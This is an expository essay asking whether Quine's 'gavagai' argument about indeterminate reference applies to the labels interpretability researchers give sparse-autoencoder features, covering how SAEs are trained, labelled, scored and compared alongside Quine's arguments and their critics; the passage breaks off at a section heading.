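# Does Quine's Argument About "Gavagai" Apply to Sparse-Autoencoder Features?

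## Activations, sparse autoencoders and feature labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger one into parts called features. Each feature usually gets a short label in ordinary language, such as "Arabic script". In 1960 the philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. He argued that nothing the speaker says or does could settle whether the word refers to rabbits, undetached parts of rabbits or brief stages in a rabbit's life. Does his argument also apply to feature labels?

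In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) compares interpreting AI systems to "radical interpretation", the project of working out from scratch what a person believes, wants and means, and counts Quine's 1960 work among that project's forerunners. Whether Quine's argument applies to features depends on how researchers find and label them.

### Activation vectors and neurons

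A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector, which later layers use. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examines a small one-layer model. The layer studied has 512 neurons, so each token's activation vector contains 512 numbers, one per neuron. These numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed weighted combination of neurons, where the weights can be positive or negative.

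Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things with no evident connection. For years this made it hard to read an activation vector in the obvious way, by finding which inputs activate each neuron. One neuron in the model Bricken and colleagues studied responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image model responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. When a rater (one of the paper's authors, who did not know which items were neurons) scored how interpretable the neurons were, the median neuron scored zero because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported GPT-4-written descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in a GPT-2 model. A little over 1,000 of these descriptions scored 0.8 or better, and the vast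 majority scored poorly.

The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction instead of its own neuron. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few features are active at once, they seldom interfere with one another, so the network can still use them. Each neuron is then involved in many features, which makes it hard to interpret on its own.

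Researchers now dispute this account. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic examples, and estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the model Qwen3-32B (a neuron's positive and negative activity, taken separately) have one main function. Cammarata acknowledges that this estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on the threshold for what counts as one thing. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that written descriptions of neurons in a related model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, when the comparison was random text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. One neuron adds the token "John" in response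 to both a question about a password cracker (John the Ripper is a password-cracking tool) and a question about the author of a Gospel, so it looks polysemantic only if its output is ignored. The paper found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. On the other side, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. Few interpretability tools work on neurons still, and problems with neurons are what led researchers to SAEs.

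### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes in an activation vector x, turns it into a much longer list of numbers that are mostly zero, and rebuilds x from that list. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write the two halves in the standard form:

encoder: f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are tables of learned numbers (matrices), and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. The function σ keeps the entries of f(x) from going negative and makes most of them zero. The simplest choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. f(x) normally has several times as many entries as x, and sometimes hundreds of times as many.

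Written out as a sum, the decoder is easier to picture:

x̂ = b_dec + f₁(x) d₁ + f₂(x) d₂ + … + f_m(x) d_m

Each dᵢ is a column of W_dec and therefore a direction in activation space. The number fᵢ(x) is how strongly the feature is active on this input. So a feature consists of a direction and a rule, fixed by the encoder, for how active it is on any input. The full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. A feature's firing pattern is the set of inputs on which it is active, together with its strength on each.

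Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

The squared distance between x and its reconstruction measures the error. S measures how far f(x) is from sparse, most simply as the sum of all the strengths (the L1 penalty), and the coefficient λ sets the weight of S relative to the error. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this loss with the L1 penalty. Training usually also keeps every direction at length 1. Otherwise, halving a strength and doubling the length of its direction would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

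A toy case with two numbers shows the parts at work. Let x = (3, 4), and let the dictionary hold three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), with b_dec at zero. Let the rows of the encoder be (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with offsets 0, 0 and −0.2. The encoder computes

- 3 − 4 = −1 for the first feature,
- −6 + 4 = −2 for the second,
- 1.8 + 3.2 − 0.2 = 4.8 for the third.

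ReLU turns the two negative numbers into zeros, which leaves f(x) = (0, 0, 4.8). The decoder returns 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84), with a squared error of 0.12² + 0.16² = 0.04. With λ = 0.4, the penalty is 1.92 and the loss is 1.96. Strengths of 3 and 4 on d₁ and d₂ would reconstruct x perfectly, but their penalty would be 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. The loss is therefore lower with one active feature, although the reconstruction is slightly wrong. It is also slightly lower than the loss of 2 for a strength of exactly 5 on d₃, which would reconstruct x without error.

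The researcher makes several choices when training an SAE. The most visible is width, the number of features. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons. The researcher also sets the level of sparsity, through λ or, in the TopK design, by keeping only the k largest strengths on each input and zeroing the rest. TopK is one of several architectures; *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) also lists ReLU, BatchTopK, Gated and JumpReLU. The researcher also chooses the text that supplies the activation vectors, of which Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion, and the random seed, which fixes the SAE's starting values. The seed can matter because the loss has many local optima, settings that no small adjustment improves, and different starting points can lead to different ones.

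One way to check how much of the model's behaviour survives the reconstruction is to replace x with x̂ inside the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. For the 4,096-feature dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, the predictions worsened by 21% as much as they would if the whole layer were zeroed out. For a dictionary of 131,072 features with a low sparsity coefficient, the figure was 5.5%.

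### Where labels come from

Training gives each feature only a number, so researchers label it afterwards, using a procedure that OpenAI developed for neurons and others later applied to SAEs. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a version that many have since used. They run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each feature is active. For each feature, they show a language model 40 of the active passages, each 32 tokens long, with the active tokens marked and their strengths listed, and ask for a concise description of the pattern. Passages such as "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back" produced a label about prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often a return or reversal. Labeling a million features this way costs about $200. In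 their tests, descriptions written by people scored about as well.

The choice of passages affects the label. When Paulo and colleagues showed only the passages with the strongest activity, the labels were short and specific but missed much of what the feature responds to at lower strengths. Passages drawn evenly from the whole range of strengths gave labels that covered more, but some were too broad to be useful.

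A second language model then scores the label by using it to predict the feature's activity on text that played no part in writing it. The scoring comes in three common forms:

- In simulation, the scorer predicts a strength for every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true strengths.
- In detection, the scorer sees whole passages and says which of them activate the feature.
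- In fuzzing, the passages arrive with some tokens marked, and the scorer says whether the marks fall on the right ones.

Detection and fuzzing scores are often given as balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on active passages and the accuracy on inactive ones. Guessing gives 0.5. Fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than the other methods did in the tests of Paulo and colleagues, with a rank correlation of 0.69. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter protocol, in which two language models each write labels and test the other's labels on separate articles. Its harder tests include passages where the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active.

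*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined the fuzzing items that Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels, had stored for 500 features of a GPT-2 dictionary. The active passages were 17-token windows cut around the point of strongest activity, so the peak was nearly always on the ninth token. Answering "yes" whenever the ninth token was marked, without using the label, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979 (on marks that Chen rebuilt from the website's code), compared with 0.838 for language models given the label. A high score on such items is therefore weak evidence that the label is good. The labels do carry information about when features fire, because on windows cut at random points, where the ninth-token rule fails, one scorer's predictions still correlated with the true strengths at 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones.

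### Comparing dictionaries and changing activations

To tell whether two SAEs have found the same feature, researchers most often compare directions. The cosine similarity of two directions a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In the toy dictionary above, d₁ and d₂ have a similarity of 0, d₁ and d₃ of 0.6, and d₂ and d₃ of 0.8.

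Whole dictionaries raise a further difficulty, since their features come in no particular order and feature 12 in one may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, solve it with a one-to-one matching. They pair every feature in one dictionary with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairs that make the average similarity as high as possible; a standard procedure, the Hungarian algorithm, finds the best pairing efficiently. Song and colleagues turn this into a single score for two dictionaries A and B of n features each:

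MCC(A, B) = (1/n) · max over matchings M of Σ |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)|, summed over the pairs (i, j) in M

A score of 1 means that the dictionaries are the same apart from order and scale. Paulo and Belrose also count a feature as shared if the encoder vectors and the decoder directions both pair it with the same counterpart, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. By that count, two SAEs that differed only in their seed could share as few as 30% of their features. Bricken and colleagues instead correlated how strongly two features activated over about 40 million tokens. This works even between different models, whose feature directions are in different spaces.

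Everything so far concerns which inputs go with which activity. As OpenAI pointed out about its own descriptions of neurons, a label that scores well may only describe a correlation. An intervention changes the activation vector partway through the computation and lets the rest of the model run on the altered version. Removing a feature, also called ablating it, means subtracting its contribution:

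x′ = x − fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Adding a feature means adding some amount c of its direction, whether or not the feature was active:

x′ = x + c dᵢ

In the toy case, removing the third feature changes (3, 4) to (0.12, 0.16), which is the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. Adding 5 units of the first direction gives (8, 4). Researchers can also pin a feature by choosing c on each token so that the feature's strength is always the same high value.

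When Bricken and colleagues removed a feature they had labelled "Arabic script", the model became worse at predicting tokens in Arabic script. They also prompted the model with the numbers from 1 to 10 while holding the feature at its highest observed strength, and the model produced text that fitted the label. An SAE is trained only on activation vectors, not on their downstream effects, so they took these effects as evidence that the model uses the feature.

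Some features are easier to describe by their effects on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, though no simple description covers its activating inputs. They propose labelling such features by their effects and scoring each label by how well it can be inferred from the altered output.

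### The hope for "true features"

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues noticed that one feature in a small dictionary can become several in a larger one. With 512 features, one covered text in base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. With 4,096, there were three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one that puzzled the researchers until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary readable text. With 16,384, there were many more. They called this feature splitting, and conjectured that there is an idealized set of "true features" that the method would return if the dictionary could be arbitrarily large. Each feature in a smaller dictionary would then stand in for a cluster of true features. Leask and colleagues later specified that such a set would have to be unique, complete, and made of units that do not break down into smaller ones. Bricken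 and colleagues left open whether a model is fundamentally composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought it telling that similar features appeared in two models trained from different seeds.

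## Quine's argument that behaviour does not fix reference

W. V. O. Quine (1908–2000) was an American logician and philosopher who denied that philosophy has any standpoint outside science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* treats this "naturalism" as fundamental to all his work. Naturalism implies that an investigator could learn everything there is to know about what people mean by studying them and their surroundings. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) asked how far a linguist could get this way in translating a language that nobody had translated before, with no interpreter or related language to help. He called this task radical translation. He knew that real linguists hardly ever face such an extreme case, but it shows how much of a translation the evidence supports.

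His argument about reference runs through that book and the lectures he published in 1968 as "Ontological Relativity". Put in order, it is more or less this:

1. The evidence about what a speaker's words mean consists of the speaker's dispositions to assent to sentences, or dissent from them, under various stimulations.
2. Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached rabbit part and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and the reverse holds too. So the native will assent to "Gavagai" on the same occasions whichever of these the word refers to.
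3. Questions about sameness and number ("Is this gavagai the same as that one?") would separate the candidates only if the linguist had already translated the native expressions for "same", "one" and "two".
4. The linguist can translate those expressions in more than one way. A change in the translation of "gavagai" can always be offset by changes elsewhere, so that everything the speaker is disposed to say still fits.
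5. The physical facts settle whatever facts there are about reference, and the only physical facts that bear on it are facts about behaviour.
6. Therefore there is no fact as to whether "gavagai" refers to rabbits, undetached rabbit parts or rabbit stages.

The first four premises show at most that nobody could find out what "gavagai" refers to. Concluding that there is no fact about what it refers to requires the fifth premise.

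### Stimulus meaning

A rabbit runs past, the native says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test the guess, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in different situations and note whether the native assents, dissents or does neither. Waiting for further remarks is a poor test because the native volunteers sentences one at a time. If the language has three sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit", the linguist never sees that a native who volunteered the one for "Rabbit" would also have agreed to the one for "Animal".

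Quine's linguist needs a way to recognise assent. The linguist keeps hearing "Evet" and "Yok" in reply and does not know which means "yes". One test is to repeat the native's own statements back. If "Evet" usually follows, it probably means "yes". Quine (1968), in *Replies*, conceded that this guess is itself a hypothesis of translation, on a par with all the later ones. George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, thinks there is a deeper problem, because Quine never managed to explain what assent is. Assent has to be publicly observable, so it cannot be an inner act of agreement. Quine once identified it with activated muscle fibres, but these can hardly ever be observed outside an operating room.

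With assent in hand, Quine defines the stimulus meaning of a sentence. Take one sentence S and one speaker at one moment. The affirmative stimulus meaning contains exactly those stimulations s that pass a test in two steps. There must be some other stimulation s′ such that

- the speaker would dissent from S if the linguist asked about it just after s′, and
- the speaker would change to assent if s came next and the linguist repeated the question.

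Swapping "assent" and "dissent" gives the negative stimulus meaning, and the affirmative and negative stimulus meanings together make up the stimulus meaning. The test has two steps because of sentences such as "Someone is away tracking a giraffe". A speaker who believes this will assent to it all day whatever is in view, so the definition counts only stimulations that change the answer.

Stimulations are patterns of light reaching the eye over a few seconds, together with whatever reaches the other senses. Quine used stimulations rather than rabbits because a good fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one. He excluded anything further inside the head, including each person's "idiosyncratic neural routings", because he held that people learn a language from one another through what they can all observe.

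Two speakers' stimulus meanings seldom match exactly. Quine imagines a local fly that lives near rabbits. Native speakers know this, so when they glimpse the fly beside something moving in the grass, they assent to "Gavagai", while the linguist sees only a fly. The linguist settles for a close match and attributes the remaining differences to interference. This is ordinary induction, because even though the linguist may be wrong that "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have roughly the same stimulus meaning, there is a fact about whether they do.

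### "Is this gavagai the same as that one?"

So far the linguist has translated only a whole sentence, which Quine writes with a capital letter, "Gavagai", to distinguish it from the term "gavagai", which is supposed to refer to something. Two sentences can have the same stimulus meaning even if their terms refer to different things. Besides rabbits, rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts, Quine lists two other things "gavagai" might refer to: the fusion of all rabbits (the single scattered object they make up together) and the universal rabbithood, which each rabbit displays. Pointing does not settle which of these the term refers to, because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a stage of it, a part of it, a portion of the fusion and a place where rabbithood is displayed.

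What would help is a question about identity. Suppose the language has an expression, "tolo" say, that goes between two terms. The linguist points first to a rabbit's ear and then to its foot, asks whether this gavagai is tolo that gavagai, and gets a yes. An ear is not a foot. If "tolo" means "is the same as", then, the native has been talking about the whole rabbit. But the linguist has to get the translation of "tolo" from somewhere, and here are two complete sets of entries:

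- Manual A translates "gavagai" as "rabbit" and "tolo" as "is the same as".
- Manual B translates "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part" and "tolo" as "belongs to the same rabbit as".

| The linguist points to | Native's answer | Under manual A | Under manual B |
|---|---|---|---|
| the ear, then the foot, of one rabbit | yes | This rabbit is the same as that rabbit: true | This part belongs to the same rabbit as that part: true |
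| the ears of two different rabbits | no | This rabbit is the same as that rabbit: false | This part belongs to the same rabbit as that part: false |
| one rabbit at noon, and again at dusk | yes | This rabbit is the same as that rabbit: true | This part belongs to the same rabbit as that part: true |

Both manuals fit every answer. The evidence does rule out combining "undetached rabbit part" from manual B with "is the same as" from manual A, since on that translation the native would be claiming that an ear is a foot. So behaviour limits which translations of the two expressions can be combined, but doesn't settle the translation of either one alone. In Quine's own version, which uses stages, a linguist who translates the native construction as "are stages of the same animal" will conclude from the same questioning that gavagais are rabbit stages.

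Counting works the same way. If two rabbits sit in the grass and the linguist asks how many gavagais there are, the native answers with the word that the linguist translates as "two". But the rabbits have many undetached parts, so Manual B has to translate "two gavagai" as "undetached parts of two rabbits", and it needs similar adjustments for plurals, articles and pronouns. Quine held that these devices form a single apparatus, and that the linguist reads all of it into the native language through what he called analytical hypotheses, which divide the native's utterances into words and pair them with English words. A translation manual is a complete set of such pairings.

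In practice any linguist would choose manual A, reasoning that people are more likely to have a short word for a whole animal than for an undetached part of one. Quine accepts this rule of thumb as long as nobody mistakes it for a discovery about the native's speech. He also admits that he has no pair of complete rival manuals. Building the second would mean translating an entire language again without the usual hints. He considers it beyond doubt that the adjustments can always be made, but he does not prove it.

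### Evans, Fodor and the cost of the adjustments

Gareth Evans (1975) and Jerry Fodor (1993) went after exactly this claim, by looking at how "gavagai" combines with other words.

Evans's case concerns adjectives. Suppose a brown rabbit with one white foot comes by. The foot is a white undetached rabbit part, so under manual B the native ought to assent to "White gavagai". But the native dissents, and assents only when the whole rabbit is white. A defender of manual B can translate "white" as "part of a white animal" instead. However, the native also assents to "White tail" at the sight of a brown rabbit with a white tail, and that tail is not part of a white animal. So "white" needs one translation next to "gavagai" and another next to "tail". Evans thought this defeats the purpose of assigning referents to words. We assign them to explain how someone who knows "white" and "gavagai" can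 understand the two together on first hearing them, and we can't explain that if the meaning of "white" depends on the word next to it.

Fodor's argument relies on the word "and". An ear still attached to a rabbit is both an ear and an undetached rabbit part, but nothing is both an ear and a rabbit. The linguist can therefore ask whether anything is both gavagai and an ear. If the native says no, manual B, which translates "gavagai" as "undetached rabbit part", looks refuted. Fodor thought the same test ruled out "rabbit stage", because a time slice that includes the rabbit will generally include its ear. This seems to be a mistake, because the ear's slice is only part of the rabbit's slice. A wheel is likewise part of a cart, yet nothing is both a wheel and a cart. The native's "no" is therefore consistent with the stage translation as it stands.

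According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Christopher Hookway (1988) and Mark Richard (1997) defended Quine on the ground that the translations can always be changed further. The new translations may be complex and unnatural, but nothing prevents us from supposing that the native thinks that way. Quine had already allowed a manual to translate one word differently in different contexts, which answers Evans's example of "white". For Fodor's "and", the defender can translate "is both F and G" as "is part of something that is both F and G". Since nothing is both a rabbit and an ear, nothing is part of such a thing, and the answer is still no. On this translation, however, "both F and G" no longer follows from "F" and "G" taken separately. For example, the tip of an ear is part of a rabbit and part of an ear, but it is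 not part of anything that is both. Quine's behavioural test for "and" covers only its use between whole sentences, so it does not rule out this translation.

Evans and Fodor show that the rival manual gets worse as the language gets richer, but this does not settle whether the manual is false. Quine considers a manual's neatness a convenience to the person using it, while Evans thinks it bears on whether the theory explains what speakers can do. David Lewis later held that some candidates are better suited to be referents because they are more natural.

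All of these authors argued about interpretations that none of them had written out. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, set out to fill that gap, with the help of recent philosophical work on how objects persist through time. He gives detailed semantic theories for fragments of English on which "rabbit" applies to

- four-dimensional rabbits, extended through time as well as space,
- instantaneous slices of those rabbits, or
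- the simple elements that make up the slices.

The slice version is the easiest to picture. A stage theorist takes "Flopsy was hungry" to mean that the present slice is suitably related to an earlier, hungry one, since the present slice did not exist earlier. Some philosophers believe that English actually works this way, which makes it less fanciful to suppose that a native might speak that way. *The Inscrutability of Reference*, Williams's doctoral thesis (2005), contains an earlier treatment that applies such theories to tense, the counting of rabbits and compound predicates before returning to the cases from Evans and Fodor. These theories let us check premise 4 clause by clause, but they cover fragments of English, whereas Quine's claim was about whole languages.

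### Proxy functions

Quine later preferred an argument that avoids the dispute over "white" and "same". Reynolds (1994), in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls it Quine's favourite. It uses a proxy function f, an explicit one-to-one mapping that assigns an object to each object we talk about. Quine leaves every sentence exactly as it is and reinterprets the words. A name that referred to x now refers to f(x), and a predicate that was true of x is now true of f(x).

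Take a domain of three objects, London, Mount Everest and the Moon, and the mapping that Reynolds borrows from Robert Kirk:

f(London) = Everest, f(Everest) = the Moon, f(the Moon) = London

The language has three predicates and a name for each object. On the standard interpretation, "is foggy" is true only of London, "is a mountain" is true only of Everest, and "is north of" is true only of London and Everest, in that order. On the reinterpretation, "London" refers to Everest, "Everest" to the Moon, and "the Moon" to London. "Is foggy" is now true only of Everest, "is a mountain" only of the Moon, and "is north of" only of Everest and the Moon, in that order.

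| Sentence | Standard interpretation | Interpretation through f |
|---|---|---|
| London is foggy | London is in {London}: true | Everest is in {Everest}: true |
| The Moon is a mountain | the Moon is in {Everest}: false | London is in {the Moon}: false |
| London is north of Everest | (London, Everest) is in {(London, Everest)}: true | (Everest, the Moon) is in {(Everest, the Moon)}: true |
| Everest is north of London | (Everest, London) is in {(London, Everest)}: false | (the Moon, Everest) is in {(Everest, the Moon)}: false |
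| Something is foggy and is not a mountain | London is such a thing: true | Everest is such a thing: true |

Every sentence keeps its truth value under the new interpretation. For a name a and a predicate F, let |a| be the old referent of a and |F| the set of things F was true of. The new interpretation makes "a is F" true if and only if f(|a|) is in the set of all f(x) with x in |F|. Since f never sends two objects to the same object, that happens exactly when |a| is in |F|. Predicates with two or more places work in the same way. "Not", "and" and "or" depend only on the truth values of the sentences they join, so sentences built with them also keep their truth values. So do sentences with "something" and "everything", because f reaches every object in this domain exactly once. For example, if x made "Something is F" true before, f(x) makes it true now. The argument does not depend on the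 number of objects in the domain.

The proxy function also leaves identity unchanged, because f(x) = f(y) just when x = y. A rabbit, by contrast, has many undetached parts, so the step from rabbits to parts is not one-to-one, and manual B had to reinterpret "same" and "two" as a result. Evans's white-foot example raises no difficulty for a proxy function, which reinterprets "white" and "gavagai" together.

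It can be proved that truth values survive, but it is less clear what this implies about reference. Reynolds points out that for Quine the evidence for an interpretation is the evidence for the translations it yields, and that a translator using f would translate "London is foggy" oddly, as "f(London) is such that its f-inverse is foggy", where f(London) is Everest. Someone who became convinced that Everest had never existed would still assent to "London is foggy" but would stop assenting to the translation, so the two sentences do not match by Quine's own test. One can redefine f(London) as Everest if Everest exists and London otherwise, but the translation still lets one infer the existence of things that the original sentence does not mention.

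Reynolds considers the reply that this mismatch has nothing to do with reference, because the roundabout wording would license extra inferences even if f mapped every object to itself. He answers that Quine would then have to distinguish evidence about reference from evidence about translation, which is hard to reconcile with Quine's view that evidence bears on nothing smaller than a sentence. Reynolds has found a gap in the argument as Quine framed it. The theorem about truth values still holds, and it remains a problem for anyone who thinks that the truth values of sentences are enough to determine what words refer to.

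### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Physicists are used to evidence that fits several theories, but they do not conclude that there is no fact about electrons. Noam Chomsky (1968) asked why language should be different. Like every scientist, a linguist has a tentative theory that goes beyond the data, and it is normal for the data to allow several such theories.

In his published reply, Quine agrees with most of this. Conflicting physical theories can fit all possible observations of nature, just as conflicting translation manuals can fit all possible observations of speech. So far, both are cases of underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several theories, though one of them may still be true.

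But Quine says that the indeterminacy of translation is "parallel but additional" to the underdetermination of physics. He asks the reader to be a complete realist about the best current physics, including its electrons and curved space-time, and then to suppose that we have all the truths about nature, past and future, observable and unobservable. These truths would answer every question that underdetermination had left open in physics. Quine claims that they would still not settle the choice between manuals A and B, because nothing in them makes one manual correct. This is what he means by indeterminacy. Chomsky had ended by asking why any of this should cause surprise or concern, and Quine replied that Chomsky had missed his point, not dismissed it.

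The reply makes the distinction clear, but whether it establishes indeterminacy depends on what the whole truth about nature includes. If reference were a natural relation between words and things, like fatherhood between people, the whole truth would include which objects "gavagai" refers to, and behaviour would merely underdetermine the choice between rival manuals. George recognises this, and reads Quine as reaching indeterminacy only because he never took claims about reference to concern a hidden relation of that sort. For Quine, saying that a foreigner's word refers to rabbits is only saying that some manual that fits the behaviour pairs it with our word "rabbit". George adds that Quine assumed this more than he defended it.

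Premise 5 relies on the same assumption and combines two claims. The first is physicalism, which in Quine's version, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that either the physical facts determine the facts about a subject or there are no facts about it. The second is that the only physical facts relevant to meaning are facts about observable behaviour. A critic can accept the first claim and reject the second, since facts about a speaker's brain are physical too.

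Quine considers this objection using the example of a bilingual whose nervous system pairs the sentences of two languages in one particular way. He grants that there may be such a pairing, but replies that a second bilingual could have a different and incompatible pairing "somehow in his nerves" and still match the first in every disposition to speak within either language. That is surely possible, but it shows only that behaviour does not reveal the pairing. To conclude that the pairing does not matter to what the bilinguals mean, Quine also needs the premise that meaning is entirely public, which the critic can reject.

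### The argument from above

Rival translations of "gavagai" do not change the truth values of the native's sentences. Quine also made a stronger claim, that two acceptable translations of one sentence may differ in truth value, and he called his argument for it the argument from above. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with two translators who both believe a physical theory A. Another theory, B, agrees with A on everything observable but differs about what is unobservable. Both translators match the native's observation sentences to their own by stimulus meaning, but one then attributes theory A to the native and the other theory B. All the behavioural evidence fits both attributions, although the translators themselves are not in doubt about physics. If that evidence is all there is, nothing makes one translator right and the other wrong.

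Robert Kirk (1986) replied that the argument needs the claim that matching stimulus meanings exhaust the facts about translation and still fail to pick out a single manual. If Quine assumes that claim, indeterminacy already follows, and the two physical theories add nothing to the argument. If he does not, the existence of theories A and B shows only that the translators lack evidence. Kirk seems right, so the argument from above depends on premise 5 as much as the argument about rabbits does.

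### Reference relative to a background language

If behaviour leaves open what the native's words refer to, it should also leave open what an English speaker's words refer to. Quine accepts that we could, if we were perverse enough, interpret a neighbour's "rabbit" as referring to rabbit stages. Simon Blackburn, John Searle and Hans-Johann Glock all objected that this leads to an absurdity, because each of us would then have to accept that the reference of our own words is open too, and surely a speaker knows whether she means rabbits or rabbit stages.

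Quine says in "Ontological Relativity" that reference makes sense only relative to a background language. A linguist who reports that "gavagai" refers to rabbits has paired a native word with an English one, under some translation manual. If someone then asks what the English word "rabbit" refers to, any informative answer will pair English words with those of another language, or with other English words by way of a proxy function. One can ask the same question about the words in that answer, which starts a regress. Quine compared this to the position of a body, which is always relative to some coordinate system. To say where that coordinate system is, one needs another. In practice we stop by pointing at something. With reference, he says, we stop by acquiescing in our mother tongue and taking its words at face value.

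George distinguishes the claim that reference is relative to a manual from the claim that it is indeterminate, meaning that several manuals are equally correct. Quine tended to conflate the two, but the first does not imply the second, since there might be exactly one correct manual for each pair of languages. The distinction helps with the worry about one's own words. Suppose Quine has a neighbour, Smith, with the same speech dispositions. Quine holds that some adequate manual pairs Smith's "rabbit" with "cabbage", yet he insists that his own "rabbit" refers to rabbits. This looks inconsistent, because Smith can say the same of Quine. On George's account, Quine claims no private access to his own meanings. He does not work out from evidence what "rabbit" refers to, because part of speaking English is agreeing at once that "rabbit" refers to rabbits. That sentence is as trivial as "'Rabbits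 are herbivores' is true if and only if rabbits are herbivores".

Quine also cannot discover that the reference of his own words is open by taking Smith's position. He would then be speaking Smith's language and taking its words at face value, and he would be translating Quine's words as someone else's. So a speaker who asks in English what "rabbit" refers to gets the answer "rabbits", and a speaker who wants a more informative answer has to ask in another language.

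## How the argument would carry over to features

An interpretability researcher is in some ways like Quine's linguist. Both record which inputs go with which responses, and both then write down what the responses stand for. The items in the two scenes line up roughly like this:

| Quine's scene | Interpretability |
|---|---|
| the native speaker | the language model |
| a stimulation | a passage of text |
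| assent to "Gavagai?" | activity of a feature |
| the stimulus meaning of "Gavagai" | the feature's firing pattern |
| the stream of speech | the activation vectors |
| cutting the stream into words | training an SAE to get a dictionary |
| pairing those words with English ones | labelling the features |
| a complete translation manual | a dictionary with a label for every feature |
| native expressions for "same" and "two" | no obvious counterpart |

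Rival dictionaries are not complete rival translation manuals, because a dictionary corresponds to only the first half of a manual. It contains directions and activation rules but no English, which is added later with the labels, just as Quine's linguist divides speech into words before translating them. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points to a tension in Anthropic's approach to labelling: the company sharply distinguishes human concepts from the features it extracts, yet its interpretations depend on the two corresponding.

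The comparison fails for assent. The native's yes-or-no answers don't depend on a translation manual, and manuals A and B were rivals because they fitted the same answers. But the SAE's encoder, not the model, computes how active a feature is, so a second SAE has its own firing patterns. Two dictionaries therefore share only the activation vectors, which correspond to the raw stream of speech rather than to the native's answers.

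A feature's activity is also more like the sentence "Gavagai" than the term "gavagai". A feature labelled "Arabic script" might be equivalent to the term "Arabic script" or to the sentence "Here is some Arabic script". Chalmers allows that some features correspond to concepts, some to whole propositions, some to attitudes such as goals, and some to nothing representational at all. Only terms refer, and Quine thought that stimulus meaning does not settle which of a speaker's words are terms. His linguist can at least study how the native counts and identifies things. A model that correctly answers "How many rabbits are there?" must do something similar somewhere, but a single feature's firing pattern does not show where. If nothing about a feature works like a term, it may be a mistake to ask whether the feature refers to rabbits or to rabbit parts.

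Labels also don't have to fit together as the translations in a manual do. Manual B had to retranslate "tolo" as well as "gavagai", but each label is usually written and scored separately, so a researcher could change "rabbit" to "undetached rabbit part" on one feature without changing any other label. This makes rival labels much easier to construct than rival manuals, but only because the labels aren't required to fit together. If we had an account of how the model combines a feature for "white" with a feature for "rabbit", Evans's objection about the white foot would apply to labels too.

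Quine's linguist ignores everything inside the native's head, whereas interpretability researchers mostly study the inside of the model. A version of his argument about features therefore has to show that rival labels also fit everything that happens in the network, including what happens when researchers alter an activation.

### Vehicles and contents

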